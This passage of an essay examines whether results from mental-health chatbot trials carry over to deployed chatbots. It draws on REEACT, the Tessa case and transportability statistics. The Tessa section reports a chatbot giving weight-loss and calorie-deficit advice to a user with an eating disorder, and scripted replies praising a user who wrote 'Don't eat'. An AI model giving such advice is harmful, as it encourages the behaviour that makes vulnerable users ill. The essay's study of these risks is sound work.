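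Gilbody and colleagues blame low use more than the programs themselves. This is plausible because only 31 of the 210 people assigned to Beating the Blues (15%) completed it. If completing it had raised a person's chance of recovery by 20 percentage points and partial use had done nothing, the group's recovery rate would have risen by 3 points, well below the 15-point difference the trial was designed to detect.

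The usual-care group in REEACT was also a demanding comparison, because most people in it took medication for depression and 19% reported using computerised CBT on their own or on professional advice. The trial therefore measured what a family doctor's offer of computerised CBT would add to everything else patients might do.

REEACT also recorded many more serious events than the short chatbot trials. Over two years, 39 participants had at least one, usually a hospital admission, and two people died. Serious events affected 7% of the Beating the Blues group, 4% of the MoodGYM group and 6% of the usual care group. Both deaths were in the Beating the Blues group, but two are too few for a useful comparison. Clinicians lacked the information to assess one event and judged none of the others to be even possibly related to the programs.

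Even this pragmatic trial excluded patients whose doctors knew they were actively suicidal or psychotic. Its participants resembled a family doctor's usual patients much more closely than those in most app trials did, but it provides little evidence about the people in the most serious chatbot cases.

### Tessa

Tessa, a chatbot meant to prevent eating disorders, did well in a trial, but the version that later gave weight-loss advice to the public was different from the one tested.

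*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how the original version of the chatbot Tessa worked. Researchers turned an established online program into eight conversations on subjects such as media images, exercise and binge eating. They wrote Tessa's replies in advance, and software from the company X2AI chose among them. Tessa was for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder but did not have one. The researchers used a questionnaire to screen out women who appeared to have one already, and referred them to services including the helpline of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity.

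Tessa's replies were written in advance, but some were still unsafe because the script offered encouragement whatever the user had written. When Tessa asked for a small healthy-eating goal, one user answered "Don't eat", and Tessa told the user to "pat yourself on the back". Another user wrote that they felt best about their body when underweight, and Tessa praised them for recognising a moment of confidence.

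Seven members of the team read transcripts every month for six months, covering 52,129 comments from 2,409 users. They replaced much of the praise with neutral wording and switched off features that interrupted the program. In the 26,305 comments they reviewed from 10 March 2020 onwards, they found only several minor errors. The reading took no more than 60 hours in total. Chan and colleagues advised developers to keep reviewing transcripts even after they "finalized" a chatbot, because any later change could introduce new problems.

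*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (Fitzsimmons-Craft et al., 2022) then reported a trial of 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder, half of whom were put on a waiting list for comparison. After six months, concerns about weight and shape had fallen by 0.19 standard deviations more among women assigned to the chatbot than among those on the waiting list. Their odds of remaining free of an eating disorder were about twice as high (confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). The chatbot had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety or the belief that thinness is ideal. This was a good though modest result for a cheap program without human therapists.

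NEDA began offering Tessa as a free resource in February 2022, according to the Houston Herald. That year the supplier, by then called Cass, upgraded its system. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that the upgrade included a generative AI question-and-answer feature, so Tessa could write replies that no researcher had seen. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, says NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, says nobody told the charity about the change and the charity would not have agreed to it.

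In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked the chatbot Tessa how it supported people with such disorders. Tessa went on to suggest losing one to two pounds a week, eating no more than 2,000 calories a day and keeping a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Maxwell sent NEDA screenshots, and it withdrew the chatbot on 30 May, less than 24 hours later.

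The advice could encourage the behaviour that makes people with eating disorders ill, although it would be unremarkable on a dieting website. An existing eating disorder is therefore a plausible effect modifier. The trial had excluded people who had one, but NEDA's website is an obvious place for them to seek help. The charity had also announced that its helpline would close and had described Tessa to volunteers as part of its move towards AI, although Thompson later said the two decisions were separate.

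NEDA and Cass had both had earlier warnings. In October 2022, NEDA received screenshots in which Tessa told the head of another eating-disorder charity to replace "unhealthy" snacks with healthy ones. Rauws says this text was part of the script and did not come from generative AI. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the original team, denies that her team wrote it. If both are right, someone else had also changed the script. Early in 2023, Cass dealt with another answer that fell outside NEDA's guidelines. Rauws says the generative feature produced that one.

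Cass corrected each problem after hearing about it. That works reasonably well for a script, where deleting a bad reply prevents Tessa from using it again, but less well for generated text, because a model can phrase the same bad advice in many other ways.

Michigan Public does not report how many people received the weight-loss advice or whether anyone became ill because of it, so any harm from Tessa is unmeasured. The case does show that a trial can guarantee little once a supplier changes the product. The finding that the scripted version helped women at risk still stands, but NEDA's visitors were no longer using that version. The developers of JEM, another rule-based chatbot about eating disorders and body image, evaluated it again after release. Sharp, Marini and colleagues (2026), in *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*, surveyed its public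 users after an earlier study in a research setting.

### When trials and routine data agree

These cases are memorable partly because something went wrong, so a list of them exaggerates how often trials mislead. In 2000, John Concato and two colleagues compared randomised trials with observational studies on five medical questions and found that the results were very similar on average. The RCT-DUPLICATE project, which published its main results in 2023, tried to reproduce the results of 32 drug trials using insurance records. The results agreed well overall, and agreed better where researchers could use the records to copy a trial's design closely.

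This is encouraging for learning about chatbots from records of ordinary use, but less reassuring about people whom trials exclude. RCT-DUPLICATE selected patients who resembled those in the original trials, so agreement mainly showed that careful analysis could make up for the lack of random assignment. The project did not test whether the drugs had the same effects in other patients. Insurance records also identify the drug and date of each prescription, so they are far more precise than survey answers about how often someone uses AI.

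Trial participants can also be more typical than critics expect. *To whom do the results of the multicenter, randomized, controlled INSECT trial* examined a surgical trial at 25 hospitals. At the Heidelberg hospital, 60 of 130 eligible patients entered the trial, and they did not differ from those who stayed out on the characteristics compared. But surgeons meet their patients before inviting them into a study, while researchers who recruit chatbot users through advertisements know almost nothing about the people who see the advertisements and don't respond.

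Kenneth Rothman and two colleagues went further in 2013 and argued that researchers should often avoid representative samples. They thought the aim of science is to understand how causes work, and that a well-controlled comparison serves this aim better than a representative sample does. A representative sample can also be inefficient, because it includes very few people from any small group. A trial that deliberately enrolled 200 people prone to delusions would reveal far more about how a chatbot affects them than a representative trial of 1,000 people.

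Their argument is a convincing reason not to judge a chatbot trial by how closely its participants match the public. But a company that wants to estimate how many people its chatbot will harm still has to know how the chatbot affects each kind of user and how many users of each kind it has.

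## The mathematics of carrying a trial result to another population

A trial can estimate how a chatbot affects different kinds of users, and a survey or a company's records can show how many users of each kind there are. The theory of transportability sets out when researchers can combine the two and what formula to use.

### The average in a trial and the average in public

Statisticians call Yᵢ(1) and Yᵢ(0), person i's outcomes with and without the chatbot, potential outcomes. A trial estimates the average difference between them among its participants:

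E[Y(1) − Y(0) | trial]

E stands for an average, and the vertical bar means "among". A question about the public concerns a different average:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | target]

In an invented example, 1,000 people join a chatbot trial, and half of each risk group gets the chatbot. A month later, everyone answers a questionnaire about dependence on technology, on which higher scores are worse.

| | Average score with the chatbot | Average score without it | Effect | Share of the trial | Share of the public |
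|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk users | 1.4 | 1.5 | −0.1 | 80% | 50% |
| High-risk users | 2.9 | 2.5 | +0.4 | 20% | 50% |

The average effect in the trial is

0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0

and the average effect in the public is

0.5 × (−0.1) + 0.5 × 0.4 = +0.15

A trial ten times as large would still find no average effect, because zero is the right answer for people like its participants.

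Whether a characteristic is an effect modifier can depend on how researchers express the effect. Suppose a chatbot doubles everyone's risk of a crisis, from 1% to 2% in one group and from 10% to 20% in another. The risk ratio is 2 in both groups, but the chatbot causes one extra crisis per 100 people in the low-risk group and ten in the high-risk group. To estimate how many people the chatbot would harm, researchers need the risk difference, which here depends on how likely people were to have a crisis without the chatbot.

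### Marking where two populations differ

The computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that the literature, including Shadish and colleagues' textbook, consists mainly of "threats", or reasons why a result might not carry over. They set out instead to state the assumptions under which it would. They suggest that researchers tend to avoid this because stating an assumption invites criticism and giving a warning makes them look prudent.

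Their tool is the selection diagram. In an ordinary causal diagram, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. A selection diagram adds nodes labelled S, which point to any variable that may come about differently in the two populations. For the invented trial, the diagram is

S → risk → dependence ← chatbot

S stands for whatever gives the public a larger share of high-risk users. The diagram's most important assumption is that S has no arrow to dependence, which implies that people with the same level of risk respond to the chatbot in the same way in both populations.

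An effect is transportable if researchers can calculate it for the target population from the trial's results and observations of the target. The simplest test is to look for measured characteristics that block every path from S to the outcome. Holding a variable fixed usually blocks the paths that run through it, so comparing people with the same risk blocks the only path in this diagram. If such characteristics exist and the treatment cannot change them, the transport formula is

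P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

Here x is the treatment (having the chatbot or not), y is an outcome, and z is a group of people with the same measured characteristics. The expression do(x) means that someone sets the treatment, as researchers do in a trial, instead of letting people choose it. P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of outcome y among trial participants in group z who were given treatment x. An asterisk marks the target population, so P\*(z) is the share of the target population in group z. The symbol Σ means summing over all groups. The result, P\*(y | do(x)), is the probability of outcome y if everyone in the target population got treatment x.

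Applying the formula with and without the chatbot and subtracting gives the version for average effects, which is the calculation in the example:

effect in the target = Σ (effect in group z) × P\*(z)

The original formula uses probabilities, so researchers can also apply it to the share of people whose score passes some threshold of harm, which an average would not show.

Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate the formula with a trial in Los Angeles and a target population in New York, where people are older. Researchers take the effect at each age from Los Angeles and the mix of ages from New York.

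Recruitment also makes trial participants differ from the target population. Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, start from this problem and arrive at the same averaging over groups. They call extending a trial's result generalizability when everyone in the target population would have been eligible for the trial, and transportability when some would not. A conclusion about everyone who uses ChatGPT requires transportability, because some users would not have been eligible.

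### When simple averaging gives the wrong answer

The right formula depends on why two populations differ. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, the researchers in Los Angeles recorded language skills instead of age. These skills are related to age but do not themselves affect the outcome. If skills differ in New York because people there are older, the trial result may need adjusting. But if both cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers acquire the skills earlier, the result applies unchanged, and adjusting for skills would introduce an error. The data on skills could look the same in both cases.

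A company could make this mistake with an automatic risk detector. Suppose 20% of the public is high-risk, as in the trial, but an oversensitive detector flags 50% as high-risk. The formula would then give an average effect of +0.15 when the true effect is 0.

Amount of use is a harder case, because having the chatbot affects it. Pearl and Bareinboim discuss a variable of this kind that lies between treatment and outcome, such as a biological marker that a drug changes. The weights must then come from people in the target population who have the treatment:

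P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z | x)

This version assumes that no unmeasured factor affects both z and the treatment, or both z and the outcome. Hours of chatbot use would violate the assumption if lonely people used the chatbot more and also became dependent more easily:

S → hours of use ← loneliness → dependence

Two arrows in the causal diagram point to hours of use, so the path through it is blocked unless researchers hold hours of use fixed, which opens it. Comparing voice and text users who talked for equally long can therefore mislead. Similarly, someone who chats for two hours in a trial that asks for ten minutes a day is probably lonelier than someone who chats that long with a publicly deployed chatbot, and is therefore a poor guide to that user unless researchers also account for loneliness.

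If S points directly at the outcome, meaning that the populations differ in something that directly affects it, no adjustment is possible because no variable lies between S and the outcome to hold fixed. Researchers could then estimate the effect only from the target population's own data, and only if nothing confounded chatbot use with the outcome. If a difference affects only who takes up the treatment, the effect on the population as a whole carries over unchanged, because random assignment has already removed that difference's influence from the trial.

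For more complicated diagrams, Pearl and Bareinboim use three algebraic rules called the do-calculus. They had proved earlier that if these rules cannot produce a formula for the effect, no formula exists without further assumptions. This result covers the worst case, in which every variable may modify the effect. Researchers who assume that some variables do not modify it can carry over more results.

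### The assumptions

| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A valid trial | The groups are comparable and taking part does not itself change the outcome | People in the comparison group use a chatbot anyway |
| All relevant effect modifiers measured | People with the same measured characteristics respond alike in the trial and the target | High-risk users in public are also more isolated, and isolation makes the effect worse |
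| Positivity | Every kind of person in the target had some chance of being in the trial | The trial excluded people with psychosis |
| Same treatment version | The target population uses what the trial tested | The company updates the model |
| Same outcome | The trial measured what the conclusion is about | The trial measured dependence after a month, but the question is about a year |

Researchers have the most control over the validity of the trial itself. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists unsanctioned chatbot use in the comparison group and model updates during the study among the AI-specific threats to validity, and recommends fixing the model version. Fixing the version protects the trial, but the tested version may be out of date by the time the results appear.

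Researchers cannot use the trial data and a list of the target population's characteristics to establish that they have measured every relevant effect modifier. Dahabreh and colleagues call this assumption strong and untestable. Researchers can relax it slightly if they want to estimate only the chatbot's effect and not the scores themselves. For example, high-risk members of the public might score 3.5 with the chatbot and 3.1 without it, compared with 2.9 and 2.5 in the trial. The formula would get their scores wrong but would still give the correct effect of +0.4.

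Positivity is easier to check, at least in principle, and not every exclusion violates it. Dahabreh and colleagues point out that an exclusion does no harm if it concerns something irrelevant to the outcome, as may be true of a rule that participants must live in a certain city. If 2% of the public has a history of psychosis and this changes the chatbot's effect, the formula contains the term

0.02 × (effect on people with a history of psychosis)

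and a trial that excluded them provides no value for it.

A trial result can sometimes carry over to a different version of the chatbot. Pearl and Bareinboim note that predicting the effect of one version of a treatment from experiments with another is a special case of their theory. Researchers would still need to know how the versions differ and measure the variables through which that difference affects the outcome.

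### Weighting, outcome modelling and a combination

Researchers can apply the transport formula by giving some participants more weight than others. In the invented trial, low-risk users are 80% of participants but 50% of the public, so each gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Each high-risk user gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The 800 low-risk participants then count as 500 people, and the 200 high-risk participants also count as 500, which matches the public's even split.

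When there are many characteristics to account for, researchers pool the trial with a sample of the target population and estimate p, the probability that a person with given characteristics belongs to the trial. They then weight each trial participant by (1 − p)/p. Stephen Cole and Elizabeth Stuart used a weighting method in 2010 to generalise the results of ACTG 320, an HIV trial. More recently, *Examining the effect of universal testing and treatment strategies for HIV prevention* gave participants in an African trial more weight if their characteristics were more common in surveys of Zambia and South Africa.

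Weighting makes the estimate less precise because it relies heavily on a few people. If scores vary equally in both risk groups, the 1,000 weighted participants give only as much precision as 640 people recruited in the same proportions as the public. If the trial had included ten high-risk users, each would get a weight of 50, and the whole trial would give only as much precision as about 40 people recruited that way.

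Outcome modelling uses the trial to predict each person's score with and without the chatbot, then averages the predictions over the target population. In the example, the public would average 2.15 with the chatbot and 2.00 without it, for an effect of +0.15. This works only if the model is right. If researchers assumed the chatbot had the same effect on everyone, they would apply the trial's average effect of 0 to the public and predict no effect. They cannot always avoid such assumptions by estimating the effect in each group separately, because ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 groups, more than the number of participants.

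Dahabreh and colleagues also describe estimators that combine the two methods:

estimate = average prediction in the target + weighted average of (actual − predicted) in the trial

These methods are "doubly robust": in large samples, they give the right answer if either the outcome model or the weights are correct. Suppose a bad model predicts a score of 1.7 for everyone, with or without the chatbot. Among participants with the chatbot, low-risk users score 0.3 less than predicted and high-risk users 1.2 more. With the correct weights, these errors average +0.45, which raises the estimate from 1.70 to 2.15. Without the chatbot, the errors are −0.2 and +0.8, which average +0.3 and raise the estimate to 2.00. The difference is again +0.15. If the outcome model is correct instead, the errors average zero in each group, so the weights hardly matter.

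Dahabreh and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data, where they knew the true effect. In one set of simulations, 200 of 2,000 people joined the trial, and those with larger effects were more likely to join. The true average effect among the other 1,800 was about 0.9. The last column below combines the average error with the variation between repeated trials:

| Method | Average error | Variation (standard deviation) | Typical total error |
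|---|---|---|---|
| Trial result, unadjusted | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| Weighting | 0.06 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Outcome modelling | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Combination | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Weighting removed most of the average error, but its estimates varied so much that they were typically further from the truth than the unadjusted result. But when 1,000 of the 2,000 people joined the trial, the typical error was 0.50 with weighting and 0.67 without adjustment. Outcome modelling looks best partly because the researchers gave every method a correct model, which nobody can count on in practice.

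The methods were then applied to a real trial that compared heart surgery plus medical therapy with medical therapy alone. Its researchers also recorded the characteristics of eligible patients who declined random assignment. In the trial, 17.4% of the surgery group and 20.4% of the group given medical therapy alone died within ten years, a difference of 3.0 percentage points. For the patients who declined, the methods gave estimated differences of between 1.3 and 1.9 points. All the confidence intervals included zero.

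The close agreement suggests that the choice of model made little difference. But an unmeasured effect modifier could still bias every method in the same direction. The analysis also did not have to extend the result to people the trial excluded, because all the patients who declined had been eligible.

### Testing how much the answer depends on the assumptions

Since researchers cannot verify that they have measured every effect modifier, they can calculate how wrong the assumption would have to be to change their conclusion. This is called sensitivity analysis. Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences*, summarise the problem in a single quantity, δ (delta). It is the average effect on trial participants minus the average effect on people in the target population with the same measured characteristics. If δ is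 the same in every group, then

corrected effect = transported effect − δ

The transported effect in the invented example is +0.15. If members of the public respond 0.1 points worse than trial participants with the same risk, δ is −0.1 and the corrected effect is +0.25. The chatbot would reduce dependence only if δ were above 0.15.

A fairly small unmeasured difference between the populations would be enough. The effects on low-risk and high-risk users differ by 0.5 points. If an unmeasured characteristic changed the effect by the same amount, and were 30 percentage points more common in one population than in the other among people with the same risk, δ would be 0.15.

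Dahabreh and colleagues tried their method on a ten-centre trial of a hepatitis C drug. They treated one centre as the trial and another as the target population, and estimated the drug's effect on the number of platelets (cells that help blood to clot). The estimated effect would reverse direction only if δ were below about −25 or −30, depending on the method. They considered values from −60 to 60, based on how much results varied between the centres. They describe the result as only moderately sensitive to the assumption, but the reversal point is well inside the range they considered.

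They acknowledge that some readers will find a range of answers unsatisfactory. They consider this "inferential modesty" a strength, because an ordinary confidence interval reflects only chance variation and makes the answer look more certain than it is.

Sometimes researchers have measured an effect modifier in the trial but do not know how common it is in the target population. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* provides methods for this case. In the invented example, if p is the share of high-risk users in the public, the average effect is

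−0.1 × (1 − p) + 0.4 × p = −0.1 + 0.5p

| High-risk share of the public | Average effect on dependence |
|---|---|
| 5% | −0.075 |
| 20% | 0 |
| 50% | +0.15 |
| 80% | +0.30 |

The chatbot increases average dependence in any population with more than 20% high-risk users. If the estimated effects are correct, a company could rule out an average increase by showing that its share of high-risk users is well below 20%, even without knowing the exact figure. High-risk users would still become more dependent.

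### Four dimensions of external validity

Most of these methods deal with differences between people. In 2023, the political scientists Naoki Egami and Erin Hartman gave a formal assumption for each of four dimensions: populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts. These correspond to Shadish and colleagues' persons, treatments, outcomes and settings.

Carrying a result to another population requires the usual assumption about measured effect modifiers. Carrying it to another treatment or outcome requires assuming that the average effect would be the same as for the version tested and the outcome measured. Reweighting participants cannot turn a four-week symptom score into a measure of dependence after two years. Egami and Hartman consider the second assumption hard to justify once an experiment is over, and advise researchers to make the treatment and outcome as realistic as possible from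 the start.

A characteristic counts as part of the population if it varies within the trial, and as part of the context if it does not. If some participants have a therapist and others do not, researchers can estimate the chatbot's effect for each group and adjust for the share of public users who have one. But if every participant has a research clinician on call, the trial provides no information about what happens without one. To carry the result over, researchers would have to measure every variable through which the context changes the effect, and have data on how the effect varies with those variables.

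Researchers can sometimes carry over the direction of an effect even when they can't carry over its size. Egami and Hartman propose deliberately varying the people, treatments, outcomes or contexts in a study and testing how many of the variations give an effect in the same direction. This requires weaker assumptions than estimating the effect's size, and it is better suited to a claim such as "friendlier chatbots increase attachment" than to an estimate of how many people will come to harm. In the invented example, the test would show that the effect differs in direction between low-risk and high-risk users, even though it averages zero overall.

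### Extensions to AI evaluation

Researchers have begun to adapt these methods to AI. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that the people who rate a chatbot's replies may differ from the people who will use it. Paid online raters tend to be younger and more educated than the general population, and they may skip disturbing material. Their average rating could therefore misrepresent how, for example, older users of a healthcare chatbot would judge its safety.

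In this method, researchers first have a language model rate each reply as a person of a given age, education and so on would. These artificial ratings can be poor, so researchers use them only as one input to a model that predicts human ratings. They average that model's predictions over the raters and replies expected in deployment, then correct the average using the model's weighted errors on the human ratings they have. Dahabreh and colleagues describe the same combination of outcome modelling and weighting. In tests on wholly or partly simulated data, the method's confidence intervals remained reliable under stronger sampling bias than those of competing methods did.

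Guerdan and colleagues assume "no concept drift", meaning that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate a given reply the same way in both populations. This is another form of the assumption about measured effect modifiers. The resulting estimate, like any rating of a chatbot's replies, doesn't measure what happens to users.

*Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (Matteucci and Neumann, 2026) defines external validity as the probability that two independent, equally sized repetitions of a study would produce results within a chosen distance of each other. In one example, Matteucci and Neumann examine whether three language models would keep the same ranking on different chess positions. The method also estimates how large a study must be for its results to be repeatable.

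This definition is useful for deciding how many test conversations or benchmark questions are enough, but it assumes that the repetitions draw their conditions from the same distribution. If the invented trial were large enough, it could score very well by this definition, because every repetition with 80% low-risk users would give an average effect close to zero. The effect on the public would still be +0.15.

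## What chatbot trials license about deployed chatbots

Pearl and Bareinboim use "licenses to transport" to mean assumptions that, if true, would let researchers apply a result to another population. Chatbot trials meet some of these assumptions much better than others. The claim that Therabot helped the kind of people who used it in its trial depends on few of them, while the claim that ChatGPT is safe for the public depends on nearly all of them.

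### People who could not take part

Entry criteria often violate the positivity assumption, which requires that every kind of user have some chance of being in the trial. The Therabot trial excluded people in treatment for active psychosis, and the Woebot trial excluded people who had attempted suicide in the past year.

*Overlap Violations in External Validity* (Huang, 2024) uses the term "transportable population" for the people to whom a trial's result could carry over. Weighting lets each participant represent similar people outside the trial, so it fails for people who resemble no participant. Collecting more data on those people's characteristics does not help.

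Huang gives the example of a trial in northern Uganda that gave cash grants to young adults. Two years later, they had done 337 more hours of vocational training than the comparison group. Weighting the participants to resemble the region's population reduced the estimate to 207 hours. But every participant had filled in a grant application, so even the lower figure may not hold for people without the initiative to apply. Similarly, all 1,964 women in the Mindsurf trial signed a pledge to take part, and everyone in the Ash study answered at least one follow-up questionnaire, so each study's results may not hold for people who wouldn't have done the same.

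*Transportability without positivity* (Zivich, Edwards and colleagues, 2023) discusses three ways of dealing with a group missing from a trial. Researchers can narrow the target population to people like those in the trial, which is sound but means the results cover fewer people. They can leave the characteristic that defines the group out of the analysis, which would mean assuming that psychosis makes no difference to a chatbot's effect. Or they can predict the missing group's outcomes with a mathematical model built from other evidence. This last approach gave accurate answers in the paper's example about testing for sexually transmitted infections, but only with a carefully chosen model. Researchers have little evidence from which to build such a model for people with psychosis who use chatbots.

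### Bounds on the effect

Researchers can still calculate the best and worst results consistent with what they know. Suppose that the trial excluded groups that make up 5% of a chatbot's users, that 10% of the people in these groups would deteriorate without the chatbot, and that the trial shows no effect among the other 95% of users.

Of a million users, 50,000 belong to the excluded groups, and 5,000 of those would deteriorate without the chatbot. The chatbot's overall effect therefore lies between 5,000 fewer cases of deterioration, if it prevents them all, and 45,000 more, if all 50,000 people deteriorate.

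In general, if s is the excluded share of users, q is the share of excluded people who would deteriorate without the chatbot, and e is the effect on everyone else, then

lowest effect = (1 − s) × e − s × q

highest effect = (1 − s) × e + s × (1 − q)

The gap between the two is always s. Enrolling more people under the same entry criteria would not narrow it, but further assumptions would:

| Assumption about the excluded groups | Lowest effect per million users | Highest effect per million users |
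|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 fewer cases | 45,000 more |
| The chatbot at most triples their risk | 5,000 fewer | 10,000 more |
| The chatbot at most doubles their risk | 5,000 fewer | 5,000 more |
| It at most doubles their risk and prevents no cases | No change | 5,000 more |

The trial can't support any of these assumptions, because nobody from the excluded groups took part. Someone who believes the chatbot at most doubles the risk needs other evidence.

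The rarer the outcome, the more the worst-case estimate depends on the assumed limit on how much the chatbot can raise the risk for excluded people. If one in 1,000 of the 50,000 excluded people per million users would attempt suicide without the chatbot, there would be 50 attempts. With no assumed limit, the worst case is 49,950 additional attempts, which is too extreme to be useful. Assuming that the chatbot at most doubles the risk reduces the worst case to 50 additional attempts, and assuming that it at most multiplies the risk by ten reduces it to 450.

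These calculations also treat the trial's finding of no effect as exact. If the trial had 1,000 people per group and 5% of each group deteriorated, the confidence interval would extend about 1.9 percentage points in either direction, which is about 18,000 cases among the 950,000 eligible users. Even with the doubling limit, the result could range from 23,000 fewer cases to 23,000 more. Most of that uncertainty comes from the trial's size rather than its exclusions.

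Bounds can also support a developer's case. Huang shows that the error from leaving people out depends on how many are missing and how differently they respond. Suppose a trial excludes 5% of users, and the chatbot prevents deterioration in 2% of the rest. To cancel this benefit, it would have to cause deterioration in an additional 38% of the excluded users, since 0.95 × 2 = 0.05 × 38. The exclusion is therefore unlikely to turn an average benefit into average harm. But the chatbot could cause deterioration in an additional 20% of the excluded users, or 10,000 per million users overall, and still reduce the total number of cases.

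### Differences that nobody measured

Even if a trial admitted everyone, its results would carry over to deployment only if people with the same recorded characteristics responded alike inside and outside the trial. Unrecorded differences in tendency to delusion likely make this assumption false. Someone can have the tendency without a diagnosis, and two people of the same age with the same depression score can differ in it.

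Suppose that, among people of a certain age with a certain depression score, 1% of trial participants and 4% of public users are prone to delusions. The chatbot triggers delusions in a quarter of prone people and in nobody else. A large enough trial would show additional delusions in 0.25% of this group. Weighting the results by age and depression score doesn't change that rate, so researchers would predict 2,500 additional cases per million such users among the public, when the true number is 10,000.

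Trials of therapy chatbots could also overstate the harm to general users. They recruit people in distress, who may be more vulnerable than the average ChatGPT user.

Even a claim about eligible people who declined to take part needs this assumption. *Generalizing causal inferences from individuals in randomized trials to all trial-eligible individuals* (2017) recommends comparing the predictions with an observational analysis when treatment and outcome data are available from outside the trial. For chatbots, researchers could also weight a trial's waiting-list group to resemble the public and compare it with people who don't use chatbots. Different outcomes would mean that something unmeasured separates the two groups, but even if the outcomes matched, the groups could still respond differently to a chatbot.

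### One name, several treatments

The basic theory assumes that a treatment has a single version, or that differences between versions don't matter. *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernan, 2011) drops this assumption. In its example, different surgeons operate on different patients. A patient's outcome is Y(a, k), where a is the treatment and k is the version, here the surgeon.

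A trial of surgery estimates its average effect with patients allocated to surgeons as they were in that trial. If the allocation has nothing to do with how patients would respond, this is

trial effect = Σ (effect of version k) × (share of patients who got version k)

Suppose the supervised version of a chatbot lowers a distress score by 2 points and the unsupervised version raises it by 1 point. If 90% of trial participants get the supervised version and the rest get the unsupervised one, the average effect is −1.7 points. If only 40% of the public gets the supervised version, the average effect on the public is −0.2 points. Researchers who know both effects can recalculate the average for any mixture. But if every trial participant had supervision, the trial provides no estimate of the unsupervised version's effect, just as it provides no estimate of the effect on people it excluded.

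VanderWeele and Hernan point out that the version of a treatment can matter for some outcomes and not others. Therabot's staff intervened too seldom to account for much of the average fall in depression scores, but one intervention could have prevented a suicide attempt. It is therefore reasonable to expect much of the average benefit without staff, but not to assume the same safety record.

Filters make a measurable difference to what users read, so Ash's model without its filters would be a markedly different product. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a test of Ash in *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression*, another version of their paper on the chatbot. They generated 100 replies to each of ten messages about problems such as delusions, mania and suicidal thoughts. An automated judge failed 12.3% of the 1,000 replies, and Ash's filters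 blocked every one that failed. By the rule of three, the filters could still miss up to 2.4% of such failures.

Memory can also change what people do. In their trial of advice from GPT-4o, Luettgau and colleagues gave the model personal information about some participants, including their questionnaire answers. Of these participants, 77.7% later reported following its advice, compared with 73.6% of the others. The participants whose information it had also reported slightly better well-being at follow-up. The researchers suggest that a chatbot with a record of hundreds of conversations might have more influence, which could help people who get good advice and harm people who get bad advice.

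Luettgau and colleagues ran their trial in July 2025 with the GPT-4o version of 13 May 2024, so they could not test the update that made the model more flattering, which OpenAI had released and withdrawn that spring.

Human oversight can change even when the software stays the same. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* reports that clinicians promptly handled all the alerts in its pilot study, but says researchers still need to find out how much work there would be if higher-risk users were included. If a service admits many such users without hiring more clinicians, everyone may wait longer for help. This would break another standard assumption, that one person's outcome does not depend on who else gets the treatment.

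The comparison group has versions too, since some people on a waiting list do nothing, some confide in friends and others use ChatGPT. VanderWeele and Hernan warn that "better than control" is ambiguous, because it means better than whatever mixture of versions the study contained. A therapy app can do better than that mixture but worse than the best alternative in it. The app's advantage can also shrink without any change to the app, if more people on waiting lists turn to good alternatives.

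### Use that depends on how people are doing

Assigning people a certain amount of chatbot use may not have the same effect as letting them choose that amount. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* illustrates the difference with breastfeeding. Mothers who start breastfeeding vary in how long they continue and whether they also use formula. If someone else made the decision to start for a mother, she might continue for a different length of time than if she had chosen it herself, and her baby's weight at three months might differ.

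People in chatbot trials also varied widely in how much they used the product. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, the Therabot team's report, found that participants used the chatbot on 24 days on average, with a range from one to 60. Ash's users averaged 9.0 hours, with a standard deviation of 11.5 hours. Because hours can't be negative, a standard deviation larger than the average means that some people used the app far more than most.

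The formal difficulty is that mood and use affect each other in turn:

mood this week → use this week → mood next week → use next week

In an invented example, a chatbot changes a distress score by the following amounts each week:

| | Ordinary week | Bad week |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes a day | −1 | −1 |
| Two hours a day | 0 | +3 |

A trial that assigns everyone ten minutes a day finds that the chatbot lowers distress by 1 point a week. In public, people talk for ten minutes a day in ordinary weeks and two hours a day in bad ones. For someone who has one bad week in four, the average effect is

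0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 3 = 0

For someone who has a bad week every other week, the chatbot raises distress by an average of 1 point. Matching the trial's average use to the public's would not solve this problem. Someone who has one bad week in four averages 37.5 minutes a day, but assigning everyone 37.5 minutes every day would not test the effect of two-hour conversations during bad weeks.

Choice can also protect people, because someone who feels worse after talking to a chatbot may stop. A trial that pays participants to continue removes some of that protection, so self-chosen use is not necessarily more harmful than assigned use.

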